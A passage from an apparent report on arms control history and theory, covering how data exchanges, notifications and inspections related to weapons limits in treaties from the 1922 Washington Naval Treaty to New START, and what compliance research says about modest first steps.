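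Darilek accepts most of this. He finds no "clear, direct connection" between the exercise agreements and the conventional forces treaty of 1990, and attributes the cuts to the political revolutions in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The INF Treaty supports the same view. Fifteen months after Stockholm, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles under much more intrusive inspections, without first notifying each other of missile exercises for a decade.

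Gorbachev's change of policy is only part of the explanation. Brezhnev conceded the wider zone in 1981. The Soviet Union accepted the word "verifiable" in the mandate of 1983, the same month one of its fighters shot down a South Korean airliner. These talks continued after others broke down, partly because the measures were easy to comply with. When Gorbachev decided to allow inspections, diplomats already had a conference in session and a Western draft to work from, so they could finish within weeks.

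The Helsinki measures also covered all 35 states, while the troop talks involved only the two alliances, according to the OSCE, which grew out of the Helsinki conference. Darilek thinks the measures contributed most by breaking the habit of secrecy, and finds it hard to imagine force cuts coming before them. The second claim goes further than his evidence, which comes from one sequence of events on one continent. A fairer reading is that notification allowed states to make quick use of a political opening it had not created. Without Gorbachev or someone like him, the Helsinki rules could easily have stayed as they were.

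### Notices of missile launches

At the Moscow summit of May 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. A radar operator who sees a missile rise from an announced site on an announced day is less likely to mistake it for an attack.

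The agreement sets no limit on the number of tests, and no such limit followed. START, the treaty that cut both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, came three years later, but its negotiations had begun in 1982, so the launch notices can't have helped start them. START incorporated the existing notification duty. India and Pakistan signed a similar agreement in 2005, as did Russia and China in 2009, but neither pair later agreed on a cap on missiles.

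However, the 1988 agreement has done well as a way of preventing false alarms. It has no expiry date. When Russia suspended New START in 2023 and stopped the notifications required by that treaty, it said it would continue to announce launches under the older agreement. Neither government would gain much by stopping, because a launch notice reveals almost nothing that the other side's satellites and radars would not detect a day later, and both benefit if nobody misreads a test.

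The Hague Code of Conduct of 2002 extended the practice to many countries. Members promise to announce launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets and to file a yearly statement on their programmes. The code calls for restraint in developing missiles but doesn't define how much. It started with 93 members and had more than 140 by the mid-2020s.

That growth overstates the code's reach, because most members have no long-range missiles to report. India joined in 2016, but China, Pakistan, Iran, Israel and North Korea stayed out. Even the leading members did not always comply. The United States did not send launch notices under the code until around 2010, and Russia stopped sending its own for a time in protest. As a result, the code missed many of the launches its founders worried about, even as membership grew.

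### The UN Register of Conventional Arms

Before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, it had imported enormous quantities of weapons from suppliers who had no shared count of the total. In December 1991 the UN General Assembly created a register to make such build-ups visible. Each year the UN asks every member to report its imports and exports in seven categories: tanks, armoured vehicles, large artillery, combat aircraft, attack helicopters, warships, and missiles and their launchers. Members can also choose to report the weapons they already hold and those they buy at home.

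The register's design allows a partial check for completeness, because each transfer should appear in both the exporter's report and the importer's. If Germany lists 50 tanks sold to Greece and Greece lists none, a reader can see that something is missing. The major exporters usually reported, so the register captured much of the world's arms trade even when many importers did not report. The check fails when neither side reports, and it doesn't cover weapons that a country makes for itself.

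More than 90 states reported to the register for 1992, its first year, and a record 126 did so for 2001. Participation later fell to roughly 50 states in a typical year since the mid-2010s. Some of the decline came from small ministries that had nothing to declare and tired of reporting. Other absences were deliberate. China stopped reporting in the late 1990s, for about a decade, because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, which China does not recognise as a state. Most Arab governments stayed away on the ground that the register ignored nuclear weapons, above all Israel's, so it worked worst in the Middle East, the region whose arms build-up had inspired it.

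Successive groups of experts failed to agree on requiring states to report existing stocks, and no ceiling on imports or holdings ever followed. The closest thing to a successor is the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, which uses the register's categories, adds small arms, and forbids exports that a government knows would be used for genocide or attacks on civilians. The treaty restricts conduct but doesn't cap quantities, so a state can buy as many tanks as before. A campaign by charities and sympathetic governments did more to produce the treaty than the register's figures did.

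### From naval ceilings to notices

In 1922 the five leading naval powers went straight to agreeing on limits, as the Soviet Union would later ask NATO to do. They could do this because battleships were few, took about three years to build and were almost impossible to hide. On the first day of the Washington conference, in November 1921, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, listed 66 ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap or stop building. Naval yearbooks already printed a baseline, so the powers did not have to negotiate one.

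The Washington Naval Treaty set these ceilings, in tons of total displacement:

| | Battleships and battlecruisers | Aircraft carriers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and the parties agreed to build almost none for ten years. They also had to tell each other when they laid down a replacement and how large it would be, but there were no inspections.

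The limits on battleships held for fourteen years. The treaty limited the size of cruisers to 10,000 tons but not their number, so competition moved to cruisers until Britain, the United States and Japan capped those as well in 1930. The system broke down over its ratios. Many Japanese officers thought it humiliating and dangerous to be allowed three-fifths of the American total. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty at the end of 1936, and in January 1936 it walked out of a conference in London after the others refused it equality. Japan objected to ships that the treaty openly allowed, so better data would not have helped.

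Britain, the United States and France then signed a weaker agreement, the London Naval Treaty of March 1936, which had no ceilings on total tonnage. Each party would send the others its building programme every year, along with the main characteristics of each planned ship, and wait four months before starting work. The treaty kept limits on types of ship, including 35,000 tons for battleships and 8,000 tons for new cruisers. It lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, provided that Japan agreed by April 1937.

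Japan did not agree, so the gun limit went back to 16 inches. The larger problem was that Britain and the United States could not tell what Japan was building. In February 1938 the three treaty powers asked Tokyo to confirm that it was not building battleships over 35,000 tons. Tokyo refused to answer, and they took the refusal as a sign that it was building them. The treaty allowed its members to exceed its limits if a country outside it did, and in June they raised the maximum to 45,000 tons.

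The treaty parties had underestimated the size of Japan's new battleships. Japan had already laid down the *Yamato*, a ship of roughly 64,000 tons with 18-inch guns, and it hid the hull behind screens during construction. By then even the information that governments shared was unreliable. Germany had accepted similar rules in a 1937 agreement with Britain, but it reported the *Bismarck* as a 35,000-ton ship when it displaced more than 41,000. The treaty had no inspectors to measure it. When war broke out in September 1939, the parties suspended what remained of the treaty.

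Because Japan stayed out, the 1936 notification system worked best among three countries that had little reason to fear one another's fleets. Japan's absence also undermined the remaining limits, because no government would hold its own ships to 35,000 tons while it suspected that Japan was building larger ones. The powers could still agree on notices after the ceilings failed, but notices were a poor substitute for ceilings.

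### A treaty of inspections without ceilings

In March 2026, Albertson proposed that the United States and Russia replace New START with an agreement that centres on information. He helped negotiate and implement New START for the American government, and his argument is mainly practical. Numerical limits would probably be the hardest point to negotiate, and Washington wants freedom to respond to China's growing arsenal. He therefore argues that the new treaty should either omit central limits or set them safely above the old ones.

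In other respects it would go further than New START. The two countries would exchange data on their entire nuclear arsenals, including the short-range weapons that New START left out, and inspectors would visit warhead storage sites to confirm the figures. The treaty would last five years, with an option for five more. The United States could withdraw over China's build-up, and Russia could withdraw over American missile defences. Albertson wants to prevent either side from wasting money on weapons because it has misjudged the other, and he hopes the agreement could lead to reductions later. A parallel offer would invite Britain, France and China to share information and allow limited visits.

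This argument has some merit. A government that knows its rival's stockpile does not have to plan for the worst case, and American and Russian officials already know how to exchange this information.

Russia's own behaviour is the strongest objection to Albertson, who wants to build on data exchanges and considers ceilings dispensable. In 2023 Russia stopped the data exchanges under New START but kept the ceilings. After the treaty expired, it promised to go on observing them for as long as Washington did, according to PBS News. Albertson's footnotes cite Russia's refusal of the Vienna data exchange, also in 2023.

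Russia's preference also makes sense. As with Open Skies, Moscow would gain less from an exchange than Washington, because the United States is more open. Inspections of warhead storage would expose some of Russia's most sensitive sites, and a treaty without ceilings would not stop the United States from loading hundreds of extra warheads onto its submarines. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, a state accepts such exposure only as part of a bargain that makes it safer.

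Albertson could reply that Russia gives up little by promising to keep limits without inspections, and that such a promise proves little. He does not claim that Moscow is ready to sign, and he says that if it refuses, the United States should strengthen its own forces rather than chase Moscow. That may be sound advice, but in giving it he concedes that his proposal depends on a change in Russian policy, as inspections in Europe depended on a change in Soviet policy in 1986. The version with high ceilings looks like the more promising of his two, because it would leave Washington room to respond to China and still give Moscow an upper bound on American forces in exchange for opening its storage sites.

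## What happened when data exchange and limits came together?

The change in Soviet policy that let inspectors watch European military exercises also made a new kind of treaty possible. Between 1987 and 1993, governments signed four treaties that combined hard limits, data exchange and a right to inspect: the INF Treaty, START I, the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. New START followed in 2010. Each party revealed its own forces and got limits on the others' in the same agreement, so no party had to make the first concession. During negotiations, however, the parties usually agreed on the limits before anyone handed over a detailed list.

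### The INF Treaty, step by step

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach targets across Western Europe. NATO planned to station 572 American missiles there in response, while offering talks. The U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* recounts the long argument over numbers that followed. In November 1981 President Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Moscow proposed 300 missiles and aircraft on each side. Washington later suggested 140 launchers each in Europe, and at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986 they agreed on 100 warheads each. The United States presented its full inspection scheme only in March 1987. The two governments agreed on zero in July, signed the treaty on 8 December and exchanged their data at the signing.

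A limit of zero made this order workable. A government that accepts zero knows what its rival will be left with, however many missiles the rival has now. Inspectors still needed the lists to know where to go and how much there was to destroy.

The data memorandum named every missile base and gave its coordinates, a site diagram, and the number of missiles and launchers there. It also gave the dimensions of each type of missile. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), a history written for the American inspection agency, gives the updated totals from June 1988, when the treaty took effect. The United States listed 846 missiles and 31 sites, and the Soviet Union listed 1,846 missiles and 130 sites.

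Inspectors then had 60 days to check these baseline figures. A team of up to ten gave 16 hours' notice of its arrival but didn't say which site it wanted to see. After landing, the team waited at least four hours before naming the site, and the hosts then had nine hours to take the team there. The team could stay for 24 hours and look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item on the list. The first American team went to an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, and finished in about eight hours. By the end of August 1988, American teams had covered 129 of the 130 Soviet sites. The remaining site was a missile factory at Votkinsk, where inspectors took up permanent posts at the gates.

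The parties next had to keep the list accurate as missiles moved. The treaty allowed intermediate-range missiles only in listed areas, at listed facilities or in transit between them. A transit could take no more than 25 days. Within 48 hours of a missile's arrival, its owner had to report the route, including at least one location for every four days of travel. If a satellite photographed an SS-20 outside the listed areas and no transit report followed, the photograph was evidence of a violation.

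Finally, each side destroyed its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. The owner gave 30 days' notice, reported the result within 48 hours and updated all its figures every six months. Postavy, another base in Belarus, was first listed with nine missiles and nine launchers. Once the Soviet Union reported that all nine missiles had left, inspectors should have found none at Postavy and nine more at the place of destruction. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year to check such reports.

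The two countries destroyed the last missiles in May 1991. They had eliminated 2,692, the same number they had listed in June 1988. The match was good evidence that the lists were correct, but it couldn't prove that they were complete. In 1990 East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria disclosed that they held SS-23s, one of the types the Soviet Union had promised to eliminate. Moscow had supplied the missiles before it signed the treaty and had not mentioned them in the talks. Washington accused Moscow of bad faith, but the missiles were few and their owners eventually destroyed them.

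The ban had no time limit, but the right to inspect ended in 2001, after thirteen years. For the next eighteen years the parties relied on satellites and other intelligence. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden cruise missile. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

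### START I and New START

START I applied the same design to long-range weapons. This was harder because both countries meant to keep thousands of them, so a single sighting no longer proved a violation. The treaty limited each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, and gave both sides seven years to make the cuts.

The parties calculated those 6,000 warheads from assigned numbers instead of counting them directly. Under the treaty text, which the human rights group Equipo Nizkor has published, each missile of an existing type counted as carrying the number of warheads assigned to that type in the data memorandum. Fifty missiles of a type assigned ten warheads therefore counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried only six.

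New START limited the warheads actually on the missiles. Otherwise it kept most of its predecessor's structure, with a shared database, notifications, exhibitions of weapons and inspections. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018) reports, however, that the two governments wanted a simpler and cheaper version. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), they had to exchange their first data within 45 days of the treaty's entry into force and update it every six months.

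Six-monthly figures soon go out of date, so the parties also had to report changes as they happened. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. If Russia moved a missile from a base to a repair plant, it had to notify the United States and give the number. American inspectors who later visited either site could check the missile's location against the notification. The two countries sent about 1,800 notifications in the treaty's first year, or roughly five a day, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. *Anticipatory Arms Control* (Mount, 2016) reports that by June 2016 they had exchanged more than 10,000 notifications and each had made nearly 100 inspections.

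Each side could make 18 inspections a year, including ten at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the hosts told inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. If one in five of a country's missiles secretly carried an extra warhead, ten random choices would have an 89 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only one in fifty did, the chance would be about 18 per cent. A year of inspections could therefore catch a large violation but would probably miss a small one.

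Both sides met the ceilings by the deadline of February 2018. Albertson and Sokov report that Russia's deployed warheads rose sharply in the years before the limits took effect. Russia then got below the ceiling by retiring old missiles and putting fewer warheads on others. Much of the American reduction came from a change in counting rules, since the new treaty no longer counted weapons such as the B-1 bomber. The United States also converted some B-52 bombers and submarine launchers so they could no longer carry nuclear weapons.

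Russia complained repeatedly about these conversions. It had the right to inspect the converted launchers, but Albertson and Sokov write that its inspectors chose not to, in order to build leverage. Inspections can settle a factual dispute only if both governments want to settle it. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023, which ended the data exchanges.

### Counting tanks instead of soldiers

The CFE negotiations opened in Vienna in March 1989, a month after the failed talks on troop cuts closed in the same city, and produced a treaty in twenty months. The treaty set equal ceilings, as NATO had proposed earlier, but on weapons instead of troops. Weapons are easier to count because inspectors can walk along a row of tanks. The treaty also listed the types of equipment it covered.

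The parties didn't have to agree on a count before they set the limits, either. Each alliance had to get down to the same ceiling, so the size of its cut followed from what it declared and inspectors could check. The encyclopedia article *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* gives the ceilings, and FAS reproduces the declared holdings of November 1990:

| | Ceiling for each alliance | Warsaw Pact declared | NATO declared |
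|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 33,191 | 25,091 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 42,949 | 34,453 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 26,953 | 20,620 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 8,372 | 5,939 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,701 | 1,736 |

By these figures the Warsaw Pact had to give up about 34,700 weapons and NATO about 10,200. NATO's total included equipment that Germany had just inherited from the East German army.

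The governments exchanged these data on 18 November 1990, the day before they signed the treaty. Delegates laid out their books on long tables in Vienna's Hofburg Palace and collected everyone else's. Within days, Western officials questioned the Soviet figures. In July 1988 the Soviet Union had 41,580 tanks in the treaty area, from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains, but it now declared 20,694. American officials told President George H. W. Bush that the discrepancy across all equipment types was 20,000 to 40,000 items.

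Soviet diplomats replied that the army had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000 tanks since 1989 and sent another 8,000 east of the Urals, where the treaty did not apply. Their foreign minister had given Washington figures on the transfers five weeks earlier. By January 1991 American intelligence had reduced its estimate of the discrepancy to 2,000 or 3,000 items. The transfers were legal, but they left the Soviet Union with thousands of tanks it could bring back. They also helped reduce the number of Soviet units open to routine inspection from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

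A second dispute was harder to resolve. The treaty did not cover naval forces, and the Soviet high command had reassigned three army divisions to the naval infantry and given army weapons to new coastal defence units. Soviet negotiators claimed that these units' 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces did not count towards the limits. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that Pentagon officials mostly regarded this as "plain old chiseling". The American negotiator told the Soviet defence minister that Washington would accept this claim "over my dead body", and in February the Bush administration refused to send the treaty to the Senate.

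In May 1991 the head of the Soviet general staff brought a compromise to Washington, and all 22 parties accepted it in Vienna on 14 June. The Soviet Union could keep the weapons in its naval units, but it had to eliminate the same number elsewhere, half of them inside the treaty area. Half of the 933 tanks came to 466.5, which the Soviet negotiators agreed to round up after American lawyers pointed it out. Other states could also demand inspections of the naval units. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, which reproduces the official American commentary, explains that neither side had to abandon its reading of the treaty.

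The Soviet Union also made a political promise to destroy or convert 14,500 weapons east of the Urals by the end of 1995, and to leave enough visible evidence for satellites to confirm it. Russia was slow to carry this out. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* reports that Moscow agreed to honour the promise in 1996, after the deadline passed.

The Soviet Union expected a limit, so it had a reason to move weapons out of the count before it made its declaration. But the declaration was detailed enough for the other parties to identify the disputed units and the number of tanks in them. In the earlier troop talks, neither side could say where most of the disputed soldiers were. The detailed lists allowed the CFE parties to strike a simple bargain, in which the Soviet Union gave up one weapon elsewhere for each one it kept in the naval units. The United States also had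 leverage because it could refuse to ratify a treaty that Gorbachev wanted.

The parties went on to destroy more than 50,000 weapons. But Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

### Testing the first declaration

An initial declaration provides a baseline and also tests a government's honesty, because the government must commit to figures before it knows what inspectors will find. North Korea failed this test in 1992, when its declared figures did not match what inspectors found.

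North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and promised not to make nuclear weapons. The treaty required it to have an inspection agreement in force within eighteen months, but this took more than six years. In May 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged reactor fuel.

Inspectors took samples from the equipment and waste at the Yongbyon nuclear complex. Plutonium from a reactor includes plutonium-241, which gradually decays into americium-241. Separating plutonium from spent fuel removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then indicates when the separation took place. About 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 14 per cent within three years. The samples contained material of several ages, which suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium at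 least three times between 1989 and 1991. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that had supposedly come from the same operation.

American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to store nuclear waste. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection of both. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the treaty, though it suspended that decision in June. The samples had shown that the declaration was false, but inspectors needed access to the waste to work out how much plutonium was missing. American intelligence agencies thought there might be enough for one or two bombs.

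The false declaration still helped inspectors. North Korea had claimed to have separated plutonium only once, and the samples showed that it was lying. Without a declaration, the samples would have shown only that it had separated plutonium, which a treaty member may do under inspection.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires each member to declare its chemical weapons and production plants early, within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then check the declared stocks and watch their destruction. The convention entered into force in 1997 and gave the original members ten years to destroy everything, with a possible five-year extension. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents in all. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in 2017 and the United States in 2023, both after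 the final deadline.

A government can list its nerve agent stocks in weeks, but destroying them safely requires special plants that take years to build. The long gap between the two deadlines is useful because early lists allow inspectors to seal and monitor weapons that will not be destroyed for another decade. The lists also make it harder for the owner to move weapons secretly before destruction begins.

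This system faced much worse conditions in Syria, which was in the middle of a civil war. After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in August 2013, the United States threatened air strikes. Syria agreed to join the convention under a plan that the United States and Russia had worked out, and in October it formally declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By June 2014, foreign ships had taken the most dangerous of them out of the country.

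But the declaration was incomplete. OPCW experts began questioning Syrian officials about it in 2014, and Syria amended it repeatedly over the following years, adding laboratories and production sites. Samples contained traces of agents the government could not explain. A joint investigation by the United Nations and the OPCW concluded that government aircraft dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been connected to the chemical weapons programme.

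The outcome was better than if the other governments had insisted on a complete declaration before removing anything. They eliminated most of the stockpile they knew about, and the OPCW kept looking for the rest. However, civilians died from sarin after Syria had officially given up its chemical weapons.

### What the combined treaties cost

Negotiators had to agree on the limit, the definitions, what the lists would contain and how inspections would work before they had a treaty. That usually took years, and ratifying some of the treaties took years more.

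| Treaty | Negotiations | Length | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF | November 1981 to December 1987 | 6 years, including a break of 16 months | 6 months |
| START I | June 1982 to July 1991 | 9 years, including a break of more than a year | 3 years and 4 months |
| CFE | March 1989 to November 1990 | 20 months | 2 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 to 1992 | 12 years | 4 years and 3 months |
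| New START | Spring 2009 to April 2010 | About 1 year | 10 months |

The two shortest negotiations built on earlier work. Albertson and Sokov attribute New START's speed partly to decades of previous agreements and to experts who had dealt with their counterparts for years. The CFE negotiators began after fifteen years of argument about troops and could borrow inspection methods from the Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty. A first combined treaty on an unfamiliar technology would probably take longer.

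Both sides can build more weapons while they negotiate. When the INF talks began in 1981, the United States had none of its planned intermediate-range missiles in Europe. By the time it signed the treaty, it had deployed 429. Harahan argues that these deployments helped to revive the talks, so the delay may have helped make agreement possible. But the talks could also have failed, leaving Europe with hundreds of extra nuclear missiles and no treaty.

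Inspections required money and staff as well as political consent. Early American estimates for the INF Treaty were that inspections and escorts would need up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. In the first sixty days, the Air Force flew 85 missions to the Soviet Union. Each country also had to let up to 30 foreign inspectors live beside a missile plant, at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and in Utah in the United States. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, later wrote that he hadn't heard one complaint about inspections compromising anyone's security. He wasn't a neutral witness, since he had helped negotiate the treaty, but both militaries continued the inspections for the full thirteen years.

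Favorable political conditions were the scarcest requirement. The Soviet Union walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, and progress came only after Gorbachev took power in 1985. The INF Treaty, START I and the CFE Treaty all date from the few years when he wanted to reduce military competition with the West. Negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, just after the Cold War, and New START during a brief improvement in American–Russian relations. Politics, as well as the design of the agreements, therefore contributed to the good results.

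Syria joined a combined treaty without such goodwill. It made its declaration within weeks because the convention already existed and Syria faced American threats and Russian pressure. Those pressures led Assad to give up most of his stockpile, but he did not declare all of it.

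## Does a modest first step make later limits more likely and better kept?

Most of the successful arms control treaties date from a few years when Soviet policy was changing, so it is hard to separate the effects of good design from those of better relations. Agreements on money, trade and pollution provide more cases. Researchers generally find that governments comply with these agreements, but they disagree about why. If a treaty gradually changes how its members behave, a modest reporting duty could prepare them for a harder limit. But if states comply only because the duty is easy, a good reporting record is weak evidence of how they would treat a limit.

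### Breaches without bad intent

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states seldom break treaties on purpose. Governments spend years negotiating and can refuse unacceptable terms. Once a treaty is in force, officials follow it routinely because they don't have time to reconsider every obligation. Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can prove a general tendency to comply. Iraq respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate. They adopt the tendency as a working assumption because it directs attention to problems diplomats can fix.

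One such problem is ambiguity. SALT I prohibited deliberate concealment that would impede the other side's satellites, yet the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while it modified them. SALT II settled this with an explicit rule. Another problem is weak capacity. Iraq's secret nuclear programme bought equipment from companies in the United States and West Germany, although both governments had promised to control such exports and had capable officials. Many poorer countries have far fewer staff to enforce a treaty at home. States may also need years to change an industry, so an early check can make a country look worse than it is.

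This *managerial view* favours clearer rules, technical help and open discussion over punishment. It also supports starting small. Chayes and Chayes describe treaties that begin with a "low obligational ante" and become stricter as members gain experience. If a reporting phase comes first, governments can find out which definitions are unclear and which members can't count properly before a miscount becomes a violation.

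But states have a poor record of filing reports. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of these chemicals. Most of the rest were developing countries that lacked the necessary expertise. Because the protocol's limits could not work without the figures, the members then organised help, with some success. Chayes and Chayes note that governments tolerate missing reports when reporting is not central to the agreement. A reporting duty might therefore work better once a limit depends on it, which weakens the case for a long phase of reporting alone.

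Some of their evidence also suggests that tolerating breaches can encourage further ones. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required each country to place its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. The later radar at Krasnoyarsk was about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought that American silence had encouraged the Soviet Union to choose that site.

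### Easy promises and hard ones

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accept that compliance is high but reject the managerial explanation. They imagine a school board member whose district has cut its music budget, so that its orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a rival district that has made no cuts, and hears about as many mistakes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, states may comply without any threat of punishment because they choose treaties that require little of them.

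Downs and colleagues call this the *depth* of an agreement, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They model two states that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and would both gain from lower tariffs, though each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. If a cheater loses the benefits of cooperation for T periods, the threat deters cheating when:

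**G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)**

- G is the one-time gain from cheating.
- L is what the cheater loses in each period of punishment.
- δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one, which they set at 0.95.

The bracket is 1.85 for a two-period punishment and 19 for a permanent one. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating, G, grows faster than the loss in each period of punishment, L. In the example, two periods of punishment can sustain a tariff cut of 5 per cent. Even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because G would then be more than 19 times L.

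By this reasoning, states will comply with an easy reporting duty but may still break the limit that follows. The parties would have to add penalties when they added the limit. Years of punctual notices, such as those for military exercises in Europe, would not show that penalties were unnecessary.

The arms control record only partly supports this. SALT II fits, since it allowed each side to increase its land-based missiles with multiple warheads by 40 per cent. But the INF Treaty, START I and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe made much deeper cuts without formal penalties. Downs and colleagues answer that these cuts may look deeper than they were, because they are measured against the plans of a Soviet system that no longer exists. That answer is weak for the INF Treaty, which Gorbachev signed four years before the Soviet Union collapsed. It is stronger for troops and tanks, which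 he had begun to cut before there was a treaty on them.

They also point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, an ambitious agreement with many breaches that they consider deliberate. The Japanese cruiser *Atago*, for example, was 20 per cent larger than Japan had announced. Two of their other examples are doubtful. Japan had left the treaty before it laid down the battleship *Yamato*. The other example is a pair of American aircraft carriers of about 36,000 tons, when the limit was 33,000. The US Navy justified the difference with a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons to protect existing ships, which is the kind of ambiguity that Chayes and Chayes describe.

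Both camps cite the treaties on oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea. Nobody could watch every captain, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal amount. Tightening the limit achieved little. In 1978 governments instead required new tankers to carry ballast water in separate tanks, so that it would never mix with oil, and compliance was close to 100 per cent.

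Chayes and Chayes emphasise that inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks. Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The two explanations are compatible, since a port can detain a ship only for a fault that its inspectors can find. The case gives little support to the hope that time and experience alone will improve compliance, because compliance had not improved in 24 years under the earlier rules.

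### Who agrees to the first step?

States that accept a duty differ from those that refuse it, so comparing their behaviour can mislead. Governments choose their own treaties, and the reasons for their choice may also explain what they do afterwards.

This problem led von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, to re-examine Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), under which members can promise to give up restrictions on payments for ordinary foreign trade. Her data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had made the promise imposed restrictions in 26 per cent of the years observed, against 76 per cent for the others. Taken at face value, the promise cut the share of years with restrictions by 50 percentage points.

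However, much of the change came before countries signed. The share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent in the last few years before signature. The IMF encouraged members to remove their restrictions before making the promise. Von Stein allowed for motives she could not observe directly, such as a government's commitment to open markets, and concluded that the legal promise had little effect of its own.

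Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disagree in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*. Simmons had earlier estimated that the promise made restrictions up to 27 percentage points less likely, and they put von Stein's figure at 13. They attribute most of the gap to differences between the two statistical models other than von Stein's correction for selection, such as how each handles the passage of time. When they keep the rest of von Stein's model the same, the correction reduces the effect from 13.7 to 9.8 points for a country that has just had restrictions. One year after restrictions, the effect falls from 16.4 to 12.9 points, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

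They also argue that a government planning to sign may remove its restrictions beforehand because it expects to be bound, in which case the treaty caused some of the improvement that came before signing. A treaty can also both attract governments that already intend to comply and give them a further reason to continue when they are tempted to stop, because breaking a promise would damage their reputation.

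The same difficulty arises whenever reporting comes before limits. Suppose ten states agree to report and eight of them later accept a ceiling, while only one in ten of the states that refused to report accepts one. Reporting may have persuaded the eight, or they may have favoured restraint from the start. A diplomat could still use the result to learn which governments are serious about limits, provided that reporting was unattractive to governments that were not serious.

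### When does a small step reassure a rival?

Andrew Kydd, a political scientist who studies trust between rivals, explains when a concession can reveal a state's intentions. A state may want peace if others keep it, or it may want to exploit any state that trusts it. Both kinds will claim to be peaceful. A small step changes a rival's mind only if a state with hostile plans would lose too much by taking it, while a peaceful state would still find it worthwhile.

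Invented numbers show how much this cost matters. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 per cent chance its rival is trustworthy and knows that 95 per cent of trustworthy states would agree to a given step.

| Share of untrustworthy states that would also agree | Chance that the rival is trustworthy if it agrees | Chance if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

In the first row the step is easy, so agreeing to it provides almost no reassurance. Even a hostile state can easily give notice of a military exercise, as the Soviet exercise near Poland in 1981 showed. A refusal is more informative, because a state that won't take even an easy step looks suspicious. Notification can therefore expose some bad partners.

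Gorbachev's December 1988 promise of cuts was a bigger concession because it included withdrawing six tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to attack Western Europe would have needed those divisions, so Western officials had reason to take the promise seriously.

A reporting duty could reassure in the same way if it included inspections that would uncover hidden weapons. But Coe and Vaynman's work on transparency suggests that intrusive inspections can also make an honest state easier to attack. If inspections are as bad for honest states as for dishonest ones, honest states may refuse them too, and a refusal then reveals less. The most useful first step is much worse for a cheater than for anyone else. Checks that reveal an undeclared weapon without revealing where the declared ones are would come closest.

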